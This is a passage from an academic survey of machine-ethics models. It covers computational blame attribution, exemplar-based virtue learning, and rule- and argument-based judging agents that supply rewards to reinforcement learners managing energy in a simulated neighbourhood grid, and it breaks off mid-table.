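Da Rocha Costa would call the revised verdict prejudiced, but he holds that every moral judgment of an individual is prejudiced. He argues that one agent learns about another's morality by observation, a piece at a time, so its model of the other is always incomplete and cannot fully distinguish that agent from morally similar ones. The model is therefore a model of a class of agents, and a judge who uses it presumes that the individual fits the class in every respect.

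This conclusion does not follow from incompleteness alone, although any finite description of Little John could also fit some other possible agent. When Robin blames Little John for robbing Paul, the rule he applies needs only a norm and a fact about what Little John did at a particular time. Robin's ignorance of the rest of Little John's character does not turn this into a judgment of a class. His verdict may be wrong because he doesn't know something important about this act, for example that Paul had stolen the purse in the first place, but he still made no assumption about what people like Little John usually do.

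The argument is stronger when a judge makes predictions. If Robin expects Little John to rob again, he is generalising. But he can generalise from Little John's own record, as the trading agents do when they build an image of a trader, or from other people's records, and only the second resembles what we normally call prejudice. Da Rocha Costa relies on this distinction himself later in the paper, where he says that prejudice arises from judging individuals by models of their groups instead of models of the individuals. If his opening argument were right, there would be no models of individuals to use.

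The later definition is more useful. Da Rocha Costa adds to the moral model a "group identity", a set of conducts that the judge considers typical of a group's members. A prejudiced judge replaces what the individual actually did with a conduct from this set.

Philosophers who write about stereotyping face a similar difficulty. Beeghly (2018), in *Failing to Treat Persons as Individuals*, defines stereotyping as judging people by their real or apparent group membership, and asks whether it is always wrong. In her example, a lost child in a grocery shop sees someone in a uniform and expects that person to help. The child is stereotyping, but it is hard to believe that she does anything wrong. A theory that condemns all such judgments has what Beeghly calls the problem of absurdity, because it cannot separate harmless cases from harmful ones. Da Rocha Costa's opening argument is broader, since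 it also covers judgments that do not use group membership.

Da Rocha Costa describes every moral model as tentative, whereas Lawrence Blum, in *Stereotypes and Stereotyping* (2004), describes stereotypes as false or misleading generalizations that are largely immune to counterevidence. One might defend da Rocha Costa's models on the ground that agents can revise them, but openness to revision does not excuse every judgment. Beeghly discusses a Philadelphia lunch counter that in 1965 refused to serve anyone who looked queer, on the assumption that such customers were troublemakers. She argues that the staff would have wronged those customers even if they had been willing to change their minds after getting to know them.

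Under a stricter test, which Beeghly takes from the philosopher Kasper Lippert-Rasmussen, the judge must use all the relevant information that is reasonably available. A judge with an incomplete model can pass this test, but so can one with a very bad model. Beeghly gives the example of a man raised in a closed sect who has never had access to anything that would correct his contempt for gay people. An artificial judge could be in the same position if its programmer gave it a slanted description of a group and no way to check it.

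If the Sheriff, in his revised verdict, blames Tuck for robbery, he is prejudiced in da Rocha Costa's narrower sense. The blame rule requires a fact of the form $prfrm^t(Tuck, rob)$, and the Sheriff has none, so he must have substituted the typical conduct of the Merry Men. But the Sheriff does know that Tuck joined a band of robbers. He could blame Tuck for that without any substitution, provided he has a norm against it.

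Whether he should depends on what kind of group it is and what Tuck knew. *Treating People as Individuals and as Members of Groups*, by Munch and Knudsen, separates groups that can act, because their members share intentions or a formal procedure for making decisions, from social categories such as race or gender. The Merry Men are a group that can act, while friars in general are only a social category. The paper imagines a college applicant who has committed petty crimes only as part of a bad crew. It argues that this could reflect poorly on him as an individual if he knew what he was getting into when he joined, but not if the others forced him or he was unaware of what they did. An explicit code would help the Sheriff, since Tuck could hardly claim ignorance of rules he had to accept on joining.

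Tuck's membership is also evidence about what he is likely to do, and its strength depends on who else joins. Suppose the Sheriff initially thinks there is a 10 per cent chance that Tuck is willing to rob. If half of all willing robbers would join the band but only 5 per cent of other people would, learning that Tuck has joined raises the probability to about 53 per cent. If the band also attracts many people who only want to help the poor, so that 25 per cent of those unwilling to rob would join, the probability rises only to about 18 per cent. Either probability might be a reason to watch Tuck, but neither shows that he has committed a robbery for which the Sheriff could blame him. If the Sheriff also has good evidence that Tuck shares his own rule against all stealing, he has to weigh that before judging Tuck by the band's reputation.

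## Judging intentions and character as well as acts

Neither da Rocha Costa's rules for blame nor the trading agents' scores depend on motive, which is how a random trader could earn a perfect score. People usually want to know more before they blame anyone, such as whether the agent foresaw the harm, intended it or was under orders. They also form views about a person's character. Two models give an artificial judge some of these abilities. One lets it trace blame through plans and conversations, and the other lets it pick out agents worth imitating.

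### Tracing blame

Mao and Gratch (2012), in *Modeling Social Causality and Responsibility Judgment in Multi-Agent Interactions*, aimed to predict how ordinary people assign credit and blame, which may differ from how they ought to. They drew on attribution theory, the part of social psychology that studies how people explain behaviour. Their judging agent must determine who caused an outcome, who foresaw it, who intended it and whether anyone coerced the agent that caused it.

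The judge can observe what agents do and say, but has to infer what they knew and intended. It uses a library of plans, which lists each action's preconditions and effects, the agent that performs it and the agent with authority over it. A large action breaks down into smaller ones, sometimes in several alternative ways. The judge also uses conversation, which the program records as speech acts such as informing, ordering and accepting. The model has 43 rules for turning this evidence into beliefs about other agents. These are some of the most important:

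| Evidence | What the judge infers |
|---|---|
| A tells B something | Both A and B know it |
| A, a superior, orders B to do X | A intends X, and B has an obligation to do it |
| B proposes Y instead of X | Both know that Y is an alternative; B wants Y and does not intend X |
| B accepts an order without having shown any intention to do X | A coerced B |
| A knows about Y but orders X | A intends X and does not intend Y |
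| A carries out a plan to reach a goal | A intends the goal and the steps towards it, but not the side effects |

Each rule applies only if the judge has no evidence to the contrary, much like the "normally" rules of answer set programming. "Coercion" here includes an order from a superior, even without a threat, if the subordinate has shown no willingness to do the act.

An agent under orders may still be responsible for how it carries them out. If an order leaves several options open, the judge treats only the effects common to all of them as coerced. Suppose the Sheriff orders a soldier to bring in Paul's taxes, and the soldier could either collect the money or burn down the house and search the ashes. The judge treats the loss of the money as coerced because it happens either way, but not the fire, which the soldier could have avoided.

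To assign responsibility, the algorithm starts with the agent whose action directly caused the outcome. If a superior coerced that agent to bring it about, responsibility moves up to the superior, and the algorithm repeats the check until it reaches someone whom nobody coerced. That agent's degree of responsibility is high if it intended the outcome, low if it did not, and medium if the evidence is unclear. The amount of credit or blame is then:

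$$\text{intensity} = \text{degree of responsibility} \times \text{utility of the outcome}$$

Agents that helped by making one of the preconditions true have secondary responsibility. An agent that tried to cause the outcome and failed gets almost as much blame as one that succeeded.

### The lieutenant's order

Mao and Gratch built the model for a training system in which a student plays an army lieutenant and programs play his subordinates. The lieutenant is on his way to reinforce another unit when one of his vehicles injures a boy. In one session, the student orders his sergeant to send two of the troop's four squads ahead. The sergeant objects to splitting their forces and proposes sending one squad. The student repeats the order. The sergeant accepts it "against my recommendation" and passes it on to a squad leader, Lopez, who carries it out. This splits and weakens the troop, and the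 sergeant assigns that outcome a negative utility.

The sergeant's program then works out who is to blame:

1. Lopez's action caused the split, so responsibility starts with Lopez.
2. Lopez accepted the sergeant's order without having shown any intention to send the squads. The sergeant therefore coerced Lopez, and responsibility moves up to the sergeant.
3. The sergeant had proposed an alternative, so he did not intend to send two squads and did so only because of the lieutenant's order. Responsibility moves up to the lieutenant.
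4. The sergeant has no evidence that anyone coerced the lieutenant, who knew about the alternative and rejected it. Comparing the effects of the two options, the sergeant infers that the lieutenant intended the split, and assigns him a high degree of responsibility.

The last inference is doubtful. A lieutenant who sends two squads probably wants to give the other unit more help and accepts the split as a consequence. But the plan describes both options as supporting the other unit, without recording how much support each provides. The main remaining difference between the options is the harm, so under the rule the lieutenant counts as having intended it. If he had announced that his only goal was to support the other unit, the rule about side effects could have led to the opposite conclusion.

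### Comparison with human judgments

Mao and Gratch tested the model on 48 students and staff at the University of Southern California. The participants read short stories, adapted from one by the philosopher Joshua Knobe, about a company whose new programme harms the environment. They answered questions about what the chairman and vice president knew, wanted and intended, and marked the lines of the story that supported each answer. They also rated from 1 to 6 how much blame each character deserved. Thirty people judged each story.

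| Story | Blame for chairman | Blame for vice president | Model's verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. The vice president proposes the programme, and a report wrongly finds it harmless | 3.00 | 3.73 | Vice president, low |
| 2. The chairman learns of the harm and orders the programme for the sake of profit | 5.63 | 3.77 | Chairman, low |
| 3. As in story 2, but the chairman also rejects a harmless alternative | 5.63 | 3.23 | Chairman, low |
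| 4. The chairman allows either of two methods, and the vice president picks the harmful one | 4.13 | 5.20 | Vice president, high |

On the questions about the characters' minds, the model's agreement with each participant averaged 0.732 on the kappa scale, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. The rules also used mostly the same lines of the stories as the participants did, with an average accuracy of 0.85.

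The model is good at identifying the main culprit, picking the character with the higher average rating in every story, but it is much worse at judging how much blame that character deserves. In stories 2 and 3, it assigns the chairman a low degree of responsibility, while participants gave him 5.63 out of 6. The kappa figure covers only beliefs about the characters, so it does not reflect this problem.

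The error comes from the rule about side effects. Because the chairman's goal in story 2 is profit, the model classifies the harm as unintended and so assigns him low responsibility. Twenty of the 30 participants agreed that he did not intend the harm. Yet these twenty must have given him an average rating above 5.4, even if the other ten all gave him the maximum. They evidently thought that knowingly causing harm deserves severe blame whether or not the harm is the aim.

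Tomai and Forbus (2008), in *Using Qualitative Reasoning for the Attribution of Moral Responsibility*, had already found this mismatch in an earlier version of the model, tested on the same stories. They also objected that it blamed only one character in each story, whereas participants always gave the other at least 3 out of 6. Their own model treats intention, foresight and coercion as matters of degree without requiring numerical values, and it only ranks agents by responsibility. Agents who freely intended the outcome rank above those who acted under coercion and those who did not foresee it. Among coerced agents, those under stronger pressure are less responsible.

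The four stories each have a chairman and a vice president, which makes eight characters and 28 pairs to compare. Tomai and Forbus's program ranked 21 pairs, all in the same order as the participants' ratings. It left the other seven undecided, including those between an ignorant character and a coerced one, because the model does not specify how ignorance weighs against pressure. This is a better fit, though the test is small and some of the rules look closely tailored to these stories. Tomai and Forbus acknowledge that a ranking cannot show whether someone is blameworthy enough to report.

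Tomai and Forbus's model also treats ignorance more subtly. In the first story, neither character knows about the harm, but both get a fair amount of blame. Tomai and Forbus treat this ignorance as a failure to know, and assign more responsibility to the vice president, who passed on the false information. This partly addresses a limitation of the model of Cointe and colleagues, which cannot assess whether an agent should have known better.

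### The firing squad

In a second study, Mao and Gratch compared their model with a theory by the computer scientists Hana Chockler and Joseph Halpern. In that theory, a cause's degree of responsibility is

$$\frac{1}{k+1}$$

where $k$ is the smallest number of other changes needed to make the outcome depend on that cause. If a candidate wins an election 11–0, five other votes would have to switch before any one supporter's vote became decisive, so each supporter has a degree of responsibility of 1/6. If the result is 6–5, each has a degree of 1. An agent's degree of blame is its expected degree of responsibility, given the probabilities it assigned to the possible situations before it acted.

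Twenty-seven people judged four stories about a firing squad of ten marksmen who shoot at a prisoner. In the first, the prisoner dies, and one rifle has live bullets while the rest have blanks, but no marksman knows which is which. Nineteen participants blamed all ten marksmen, three blamed only the one with live bullets, and five blamed nobody. Chockler and Halpern's theory and Mao and Gratch's model both match the majority. The first gives each marksman a degree of blame of 1/10, because each had a one in ten chance of being the killer. The second blames all ten because they all intended the death, and counts the nine who fired blanks as having made failed attempts.

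In the second and third stories, a commander orders the marksmen to shoot, though in the third they refuse at first. Chockler and Halpern's theory assigns blame to the commander and all the marksmen. Mao and Gratch's model assigns it only to the commander, which was also the participants' most common answer. In the fourth story, each marksman can choose between live bullets and blanks. Mao and Gratch's model assigns blame to those who chose live bullets, while participants were divided between blaming only those marksmen and blaming the commander too.

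Mao and Gratch present these results as evidence that their model predicts human judgments better than the alternatives. But agreement with 27 people at one university is a weak reason to adopt it as a moral standard. The model assigns no blame to a marksman who kills under orders, even if he never objected, whereas participants in the company study still gave a vice president who followed orders more than 3 out of 6 for blame.

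Later theories allow for more mitigating factors. According to *Causal Responsibility Attribution for Human-AI Collaboration* (2024), Halpern and Max Kleiman-Weiner proposed in 2018 that the cost of an action could reduce an agent's blameworthiness. A 2019 extension assigned blame to groups. The Shapley value, a formula from game theory for dividing a joint payoff, can then split that blame among the members. A drawback is that the agents who contribute most to a task may get the most blame. A 2022 framework has nine factors, including intent, role, capability and character.

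### What the blame model takes as given

Mao and Gratch make explicit the conditions under which an agent is responsible for an outcome, but they take as given whether the outcome is good or bad, and by how much. The sergeant's model assigns a negative number to splitting the troop, but has no value supports or moral rules to derive this number from. If Prince John used the same program and assigned a positive utility to Paul's poverty, it would credit the tax collector, whom Robin's copy blamed, or credit Prince John if the collector was acting on his orders.

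The model also leaves out justifications and excuses. In Kelly Shaver's theory, one of the model's psychological sources, these can reduce blame after the judge has assigned responsibility. For example, a person who kills in self-defence may be fully responsible for the death but deserve no blame. The ethical judgment process could supply some of what is missing. Mao and Gratch's rules would determine who was responsible, the process's moral rules could determine whether the outcome was bad, and its ethical principles could determine whether the act was right in the circumstances.

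### A formula for admiration

The second model judges agents over many acts. *Toward the Engineering of Virtuous Machines* (Govindarajulu, Bringsjord and colleagues, 2019) formalises one part of virtue ethics, the idea that people learn to be good by imitating moral exemplars. It follows the philosopher Linda Zagzebski's *Exemplarist Virtue Theory* (2010), which holds that moral words work rather like "water". People can use that word correctly without being able to define it, as long as they know which stuff it refers to. Similarly, they can pick out good people by admiring them, and then study those people to learn what virtue is.

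Govindarajulu and colleagues write their version in the deontic cognitive event calculus, a logic for reasoning about events over time. It has operators for what an agent knows, believes, desires, intends and ought to do. For example, $\mathbf{B}(a,t,\varphi)$ means that agent $a$ believes $\varphi$ at time $t$. A changeable state of the world, such as Paul's having bread, is a "fluent". Each fluent has a utility at each moment. The total utility of an event $e$ at time $t$ is a sum over the later moments, up to a chosen horizon $H$. With the notation simplified, it is:

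$$U(e,t) = \sum_{s=t+1}^{H}\big(S_s - E_s\big)$$

$S_s$ is the combined utility, at moment $s$, of the fluents the event starts, and $E_s$ is the combined utility of those it ends. Suppose Little John gives Paul a loaf. The gift starts "Paul has bread", worth 3 at each moment, and ends "Little John has bread", worth 1. Over four moments, the gift has a utility of 4 × (3 − 1), or 8.

Let $e$ be the event of agent $b$ performing some act at time $t'$. Agent $a$ admires the act at a later time $t$ if and only if:

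$$\text{pleased}(a,t') \land \mathbf{B}\big(a,t,\ \text{occurred}(e,t') \land b \neq a \land U(e,t) > 0\big)$$

In words, $a$ is pleased at the time of the act, and later believes that someone else performed it and that it has positive utility. The definition comes from a psychological theory that describes admiration as approval of another person's praiseworthy action. Govindarajulu and colleagues replace "praiseworthy" with "having positive utility" and do not define "pleased".

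The logic has an operator for intention, but its definition of admiration does not use it. Robin can therefore admire Prince John for carelessly throwing away a purse that Paul then finds. So an agent's motives matter less in the model for judging character than in the one for judging single outcomes.

### From admiration to virtue

An agent becomes an exemplar for a learner once the learner has admired it $n$ times, and its bad acts do not count against it. If $n$ is 3, Prince John could become an exemplar by throwing away three purses, however many peasants he had ruined. The trading agents' weighted ratio does weigh violations against good conduct. Zagzebski's theory also gives contempt a role, but the formal version omits it.

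The learner then studies the exemplar's traits. A trait is a pair $\langle\sigma,\alpha\rangle$, where $\sigma$ is a general type of situation and $\alpha$ is a type of act. An agent has the trait if it has performed such acts in at least $m$ situations of that type. For instance, if an agent was truthful when talking with Alice, Bob and Charlie, the learner can replace their names with a variable and conclude that the agent is truthful when talking with anyone. This method, called anti-unification, needs only a few examples, so it suits moral learning better than methods that require thousands.

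When the learner adopts a trait, it performs the act whenever the situation arises. The definition ignores exceptions, so a seller who told the truth three times and lied thirty times still counts as truthful, and the learner may end up more honest than the seller it learned from. The learner would also tell the murderer at the door where his intended victim is hiding.

The learner can also learn traits other than those that made it admire the other agent. Friar Tuck may admire Robin only for his gifts to the poor, but if he believes that Robin also has the trait of robbing abbots, he learns that trait too under the formal definition.

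Govindarajulu and colleagues use these pieces to define a virtuous agent as one that at least $n$ agents regard as an exemplar. By this definition, the Sheriff is virtuous if enough of his soldiers admire him. They define a virtue as a trait that at least $n$ virtuous agents have, but the printed formula leaves out the requirement that these agents be virtuous, so any habit that $n$ agents share would qualify, including lying.

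They implemented part of the model by extending ShadowProver, an automated theorem prover. In their simulation, agent $a$ sells two items, one new and one old, and accurately reports the condition of each. Agent $d$ observes this and learns a form of honesty in which it says what it believes to be true whenever doing so has positive utility. When someone asks $d$ about another old item, $d$ replies that it is old. The prover took 3.6 seconds.

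This is a modest demonstration. The program's input states that $d$ admires $a$, so the simulation did not test whether an agent can work out whom to admire. The positive-utility condition on the learned trait would keep $d$ from helping the murderer, but it also means that $d$ is honest only when honesty has a positive value under the given utilities.

### The cost of judging minds

A judge that considers intentions can be wrong about them, an error that a simple conformity check cannot make. Agents can also manipulate such a judge. Mao and Gratch assume that agents speak truthfully and to the point, and Tomai and Forbus do not consider deception. An agent that knew Mao and Gratch's rules could object to every order before obeying it, and so always appear coerced. Its superior could announce a harmless goal before each harmful order to make the harm look like a side effect.

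Even with honest agents, someone has to translate events and conversations into formulas before the rules can apply. Language models can read the story directly. In *Examining Social Attribution in LLM Reasoning* (2026), Yu, Kong and colleagues tested 32 models on 7,639 questions about responsibility and blame, in English and Chinese. In one story, a general lets a platoon leader choose which of two abandoned buildings to shell, and the leader picks the one where he knows people are working. The models rated each character's responsibility or blame as none, low, medium or high. On questions where two human experts had independently agreed, the best model, Grok-4.3, gave the same answer as the experts 58 per cent of the time, averaged over four ways of prompting.

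Yu and colleagues also trained simple classifiers on the internal activity of five smaller models. The classifiers could often detect whether a character had acted deliberately and whether the character had a duty to prevent the harm, with accuracy close to 90 per cent in three of the models (chance is 50). When the researchers altered the activity to strengthen or weaken either factor, the models' judgments tended to shift as attribution theory predicts. These models therefore seem to represent intention and use it in their judgments. But most of the stories were written to make clear what each character knew and intended, and a judge watching real agents would have to find this out.

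Judging character raises a different problem, because an admirer needs some standard of what is admirable. Zagzebski's theory is meant to avoid this requirement for people, who can feel admiration before they have a definition of goodness. They need not trust their first reaction, since she writes of "reflective admiration" in *Moral exemplars in theory and practice* (2013). A program has no such feeling, so Govindarajulu and colleagues had to define admiration for it. Their definition depends on utilities, and they leave open where those come from. Their account also faces an objection they had raised against an earlier formal account of virtue by the philosopher Thomas Hurka, which is that it starts from good and bad states of affairs and so may not differ from consequentialism.

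Some philosophers doubt that exemplars can be the foundation of morality even for people. Stueber (2023), in *Our Admiration for Exemplars and the Impartial Spectator Perspective*, prefers an approach based on Adam Smith, who asked how an impartial spectator would regard someone's conduct. This approach would give an admirer a way to correct its admiration, but a programmer would still have to specify what the spectator approves of.

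A designer could avoid the problem by having people choose the exemplars, as the simulation in effect did. The machine would then not need utilities to decide whom to imitate, but it would still need a way to tell which of an exemplar's habits are worth copying.

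## Judging agents that train learning agents in a simulated power grid

An agent can also learn good conduct without an exemplar, as long as something scores its attempts. *A Multi-Agent Approach to Combine Reasoning and Learning for an Ethical Behavior* (Chaput, Duval and colleagues, 2021) uses judging agents to score the learners. The learners use reinforcement learning, in which a program tries actions without being told which is correct, receives a numerical reward after each one, and comes to favour the actions that bring the most reward over time.

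Designers usually write the reward as a mathematical formula, which people outside the field may find hard to read. Chaput and colleagues instead compute it from the verdicts of several judging agents, each with one moral value and a set of written rules about it. A designer can change the rules, or add or remove judges, while the learning agents continue to train.

The judges are simplified versions of the agents of Cointe and colleagues. They keep the value supports and moral rules but have no ethical principles or ranking. They therefore have goodness knowledge but no rightness knowledge, and the design needs another way to settle conflicts between values.

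### The grid and the learners

The learners work in a simulated neighbourhood with its own main source of electricity, such as a wind farm, and a connection to the national grid. Each learner manages the energy of one household, office or school, which can produce a little electricity, store it in a battery and share it. There isn't enough electricity for everyone, so one building's comfort may come at the expense of another's. A French version of the paper, *Approche multi-agent combinant raisonnement et apprentissage pour un comportement éthique*, reports that the hourly energy needs come from public data on three types of building in Anchorage.

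At each step, a learner observes eleven numbers. Eight describe the neighbourhood: the hour, the energy available, the energy wasted, over-consumption, independence from the national grid, the median comfort, how equally comfort is distributed, and "exclusion", the proportion of buildings with less than half the median comfort. The other three are private to the building: its battery level, its comfort at the previous step, and its profit or loss from trading.

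The learner then decides how much energy to consume from the local grid, consume from its battery, store, give to the local grid, buy from the national grid and sell to the national grid. If the local grid runs short, the simulator buys the missing energy from the national grid and records it as over-consumption.

The learners have far too many possible actions to try them all. *Adaptive reinforcement learning of multi-agent ethically-aligned behaviours* notes that just two quantities, each a whole number of watt-hours from 0 to 1,000, allow more than a million combinations. Each learner therefore uses two self-organising maps, which are small neural networks that group similar inputs. One map matches the current observation to the nearest of a limited number of typical situations, and the other stores typical actions. A table records how much reward the learner expects from each action in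 each situation. The learner picks an action from the table, adds random noise to explore nearby alternatives, and uses the resulting reward to update the table.

### From verdicts to a reward

There are four judges, one for each value:

| Value | What the judge is meant to encourage |
|---|---|
| Security of supply | Keeping the building comfortable |
| Affordability | Not paying too much |
| Inclusiveness | Equal comfort across buildings |
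| Environmental sustainability | Avoiding exchanges with the national grid |

*Designing a reward function through symbolic judgments*, a chapter of Rémy Chaput's doctoral thesis, illustrates the sustainability judge with two rules. With simpler names, they are:

```
supports(buy(X), autonomy) :- X <= 100.
betrays(buy(X), autonomy)  :- X > 100.
```

The program treats the neighbourhood's autonomy as part of sustainability. Buying up to 100 watt-hours from the national grid supports that autonomy, and buying more goes against it.

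Each judge receives the learner's observations and action and applies its own moral rules to them. The judgment is partially informed because the judge uses the learner's view of the situation but not the learner's expectations or way of choosing. The judge rates each of the six quantities as moral, immoral or neutral. If a quantity both supports and betrays the judge's value, the judge rates it as immoral.

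The program then converts each judge's ratings into a score:

$$\text{score} = \frac{\text{number of moral ratings}}{\text{number of moral ratings} + \text{number of immoral ratings}}$$

If all the ratings are neutral, the score is 0.5. The learner's reward is the average of the judges' scores. Chaput gives an example with three quantities and two judges:

| | Quantity 1 | Quantity 2 | Quantity 3 | Score |
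|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judge 1 | moral | neutral | neutral | 1/(1 + 0) = 1 |
| Judge 2 | immoral | immoral | moral | 1/(1 + 2) = 1/3 |

The reward is 2/3, the average of 1 and 1/3. Neutral ratings drop out of the formula, so one moral rating can produce as high a score as six moral ratings.

### What the learners achieved

In the French version, Chaput and colleagues describe a small grid with 26 learners (20 households, 5 offices and a school) and a medium one with 100 (80 households, 19 offices and a school). Some simulations repeated the energy needs of an average day, and others followed a whole year with its seasons. They tested seven configurations of judges: all four throughout, each of the four alone, judges added one at a time, and judges removed one at a time. Each set of simulations ran 20 times for 10,000 steps.

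The average reward rose during training, with no significant difference between the two grid sizes (p = 0.83). Learners improved on sustainability even when they received only the combined reward, though less than when sustainability was the only value. Rewards fell near the end, however, largely because of inclusiveness. Adding the judges one by one seemed to reduce this problem. Chaput and colleagues could not tell whether the learning algorithm or the moral rules caused the fall, but noted that inclusiveness had the most rules.

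Chaput's thesis reports similar experiments with ten runs per scenario. In one scenario, the learners began with only the affordability judge, and the judges for sustainability, inclusiveness and security of supply joined at steps 2,000, 4,000 and 6,000, respectively. In the reverse scenario, the learners began with all four judges, and those three left in the same order at the same steps. With a single judge throughout, the final score was nearly 1 for affordability and security of supply, but about 0.5 for inclusiveness, which Chaput describes as harder to learn.

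The rules suggest a different explanation. An appendix to the thesis, *Logic-based rules*, prints all of them, and none of the inclusiveness rules depends on how much energy the learner buys, sells, gives or consumes. Suppose comfort is unequal (an equity figure below 0.9) and exclusion is below one half. The judge then rates giving as moral and selling as immoral, whatever the amounts. It rates buying and consuming from the grid according to the building's own comfort:

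| Building's comfort, compared with the median | Moral ratings | Immoral ratings | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 90 per cent | 3 | 1 | 0.75 |
| 90 to 120 per cent | 1 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Above 120 per cent | 1 | 3 | 0.25 |

No more than half the buildings can be below the median, so the average score cannot exceed 0.625, however well the learners learn. If comfort is distributed equally, every rating is neutral and every building scores 0.5. A final score of 0.5 could therefore mean that the learners failed, or that they made the neighbourhood perfectly equal. (Two more of the rules apply only when exclusion is above one half. By the French paper's definition this can never happen, because fewer than half the buildings, or exactly half, can have less than half the median comfort.)

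The high affordability score is also misleading, because the judge's rules are a poor version of "do not pay too much". Selling more than 100 watt-hours supports the value, and buying more than 100 betrays it if the building's losses exceed its budget. A household that neither buys nor sells pays nothing to the national grid but scores only 0.5. To average nearly 1, almost every building must have chosen to sell more than 100 watt-hours at almost every step.

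The security judge's rule matches its value more closely. The judge approves when a building consumes more than 100 watt-hours and has a comfort level of at least 0.8, so a score near 1 means that most buildings were comfortable. But it has no rule for when the value is betrayed, so a building without any power would still score 0.5.

### Arguments for and against

Rules with thresholds also give learners little guidance on how to improve. Suppose a judge approves only if a building's consumption is at most 10 per cent above the average. A learner that cuts its excess from 20 per cent to 12 has improved, but its reward stays the same and so does not reinforce further cuts.

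*AJAR* (2023), by Benoît Alcaraz and colleagues, presents a second kind of judge, which weighs arguments for and against the claim that an act was moral with respect to the judge's value. Its knowledge has four parts:

$$AF = \langle Args, Att, F_p, F_c \rangle$$

$Args$ is a set of arguments, and $Att$ lists which ones attack which. $F_p$ contains the arguments for the claim, and $F_c$ contains those against it. Any others are neutral.

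Each argument applies only if its condition is met. If a building consumed 27 per cent more than the average, "consumed 10 per cent more" and "consumed 20 per cent more" both apply, but "consumed 30 per cent more" does not. The judge discards arguments that do not apply, along with their attacks. Because there are several such arguments instead of one threshold, a learner can get credit for partial improvement.

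One argument attacks another if accepting the first makes the second hard to accept. For example, "there are clouds today" attacks "the weather is nice". An argument can still be acceptable if another argument attacks its attacker. In Chaput's example, "the agent consumed more than average" attacks "the agent did not consume too much", but "the agent had been short of energy for several steps" attacks the first argument and so defends the second.

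The judge decides which arguments to accept by computing the grounded extension. This is the smallest set of arguments that has no internal attacks, defends all its members and includes everything it defends. To find it, the judge:

1. accepts every argument that nothing attacks;
2. rejects every argument that an accepted argument attacks;
3. accepts every argument whose attackers are all out, and repeats steps 2 and 3 until nothing changes.

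If two arguments attack each other and no other argument attacks either one, the judge accepts neither. Every graph has exactly one grounded extension, so the judge never has to choose between several acceptable sets, as it might under other definitions.

Here is a small affordability graph, loosely adapted from the one in *Argumentation graphs*, another appendix to the thesis:

| Argument | Type | What it attacks |
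|---|---|---|
| Spending: the building kept its costs reasonable | for | nothing |
| Payoff: the building made a profit from trading | for | Purchase |
| Purchase: the building bought a lot of energy | against | Spending |
| Comfort: the building became comfortable | neutral | Purchase |
| Excess: the building over-consumed from the local grid | against | Comfort |

Suppose all five arguments apply. Nothing attacks Payoff or Excess, so the judge accepts both. Excess rules out Comfort, and Payoff rules out Purchase. Only Purchase attacked Spending, so the judge accepts Spending too. The grounded extension is therefore Payoff, Excess and Spending, with two arguments for the claim and one against.

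The judge still has to turn these into a number. Alcaraz's work with Chaput tried five ways of doing so, including these three:

- **Simple:** divide the accepted arguments for the claim by all the accepted arguments for or against it. The result is 2/3.
- **Gradual:** start at 0.5, move up for each accepted argument in favour and down for each one against, in steps that depend on how many of each the full graph contains. The result is 0.5 + 0.5 − 0.25, or 0.75.
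- **Offset:** add one to both counts, divide the first by the second and cap the result at 1. The result is min(1, 3/2), or 1.

If the building makes a loss instead, Payoff no longer applies. Excess still rules out Comfort, so nothing stops Purchase from ruling out Spending. Only the two arguments against the claim remain, so the score falls to 0 under the simple and gradual methods and to 1/3 under the offset method.

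### Comparing the two kinds of judge

In the thesis, Chaput tested the argument-based judges with all five conversion methods and three ways of combining the judges' scores. The learners scored above 0.9 with every combination in every scenario. Chaput suggests that these judges give learners a better signal than the rule-based judges do.

The scores alone are weak evidence for this, because the two sets of judges apply different standards. A score of 0.9 from a lenient judge may represent worse conduct than 0.5 from a strict one, and the rule-based inclusiveness judge cannot give any learners an average of 0.9. Comparisons between the conversion methods have the same problem. The offset method was among those with slightly higher rewards, but it gives full marks whenever there are no accepted arguments against an act, even if there are none for it either. A fairer test would have each set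 of judges score the learners that the other set trained.

Argument-based judges can express more than rule-based judges. They can use any number of arguments, whereas rule-based judges give exactly one rating to each quantity. They also see the state of the whole grid, so they can compare one building's consumption with everyone else's. This reduces privacy, since the judges need data from every household.

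Chaput also expects lawyers, ethicists and ordinary users to find a graph easier to read than rules. He cites Mycin, a rule-based medical program that doctors found hard to understand even though it could display the rules behind its conclusions. But he did not test whether people understand the graphs better.

### When the judges disagree

With either kind of judge, the learner needs one number, and averaging the judges' scores can hide a conflict between them. Scores of 1 and 1/3 average 2/3, and so do two scores of 2/3. In the first case one judge strongly disapproves, but the learner can't detect this from the average.

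An average can also settle a conflict in a way that nobody chose. The affordability judge rewards selling more than 100 watt-hours, while the sustainability judge penalises it. Suppose a learner buys nothing, gives away some energy and consumes a modest amount from the local grid. If we change only how much it sells, the published rules give these scores:

| | Sustainability | Affordability |
|---|---|---|
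| Sells nothing | 4/4 = 1 | 0.5 |
| Sells 200 watt-hours | 3/4 = 0.75 | 1 |

The other two judges' scores do not depend on how much the learner sells, so selling raises the four-judge average by 0.0625, which gives the learner an incentive to sell. This incentive exists because the sustainability judge also gives three moral ratings for other things, which dilute the penalty, and not because anyone decided that affordability matters more than independence from the national grid. If a programmer added more rules that were easy to satisfy, each violation would lower the score even less.

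One alternative is to use the lowest score as the reward, so that the learner has to improve on whichever value it respects least. Chaput relates this to an Aristotelian principle of choosing the act whose worst consequence is least bad. This reward works badly if one judge has a faulty graph. If that judge can never award more than 0.2, the reward never exceeds 0.2, and the learner gets no credit for improving on anything else.

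Chaput's remedy is to pick one judge's score at random, with lower scores more likely. The probability of choosing judge $j$, with score $f_j$, is:

$$P(j) = \frac{1-f_j}{\sum_k (1-f_k)}$$

The learner receives only one score at each step. If the scores are 0.1, 0.8 and 0.9, it receives the lowest score 75 per cent of the time, the middle score about 17 per cent of the time and the highest about 8 per cent of the time.

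In a later talk, Chaput (2023), in *Machine Ethics and Normative Systems*, proposed giving the learner a separate reward for each value. Suppose it expects the following from three actions:

| Action | Value 1 | Value 2 | Value 3 | Value 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3 | 4 | 3.5 | 3 |
| B | 1 | 2 | 3.5 | 3 |
| C | 5 | 3 | 2.5 | 3 |

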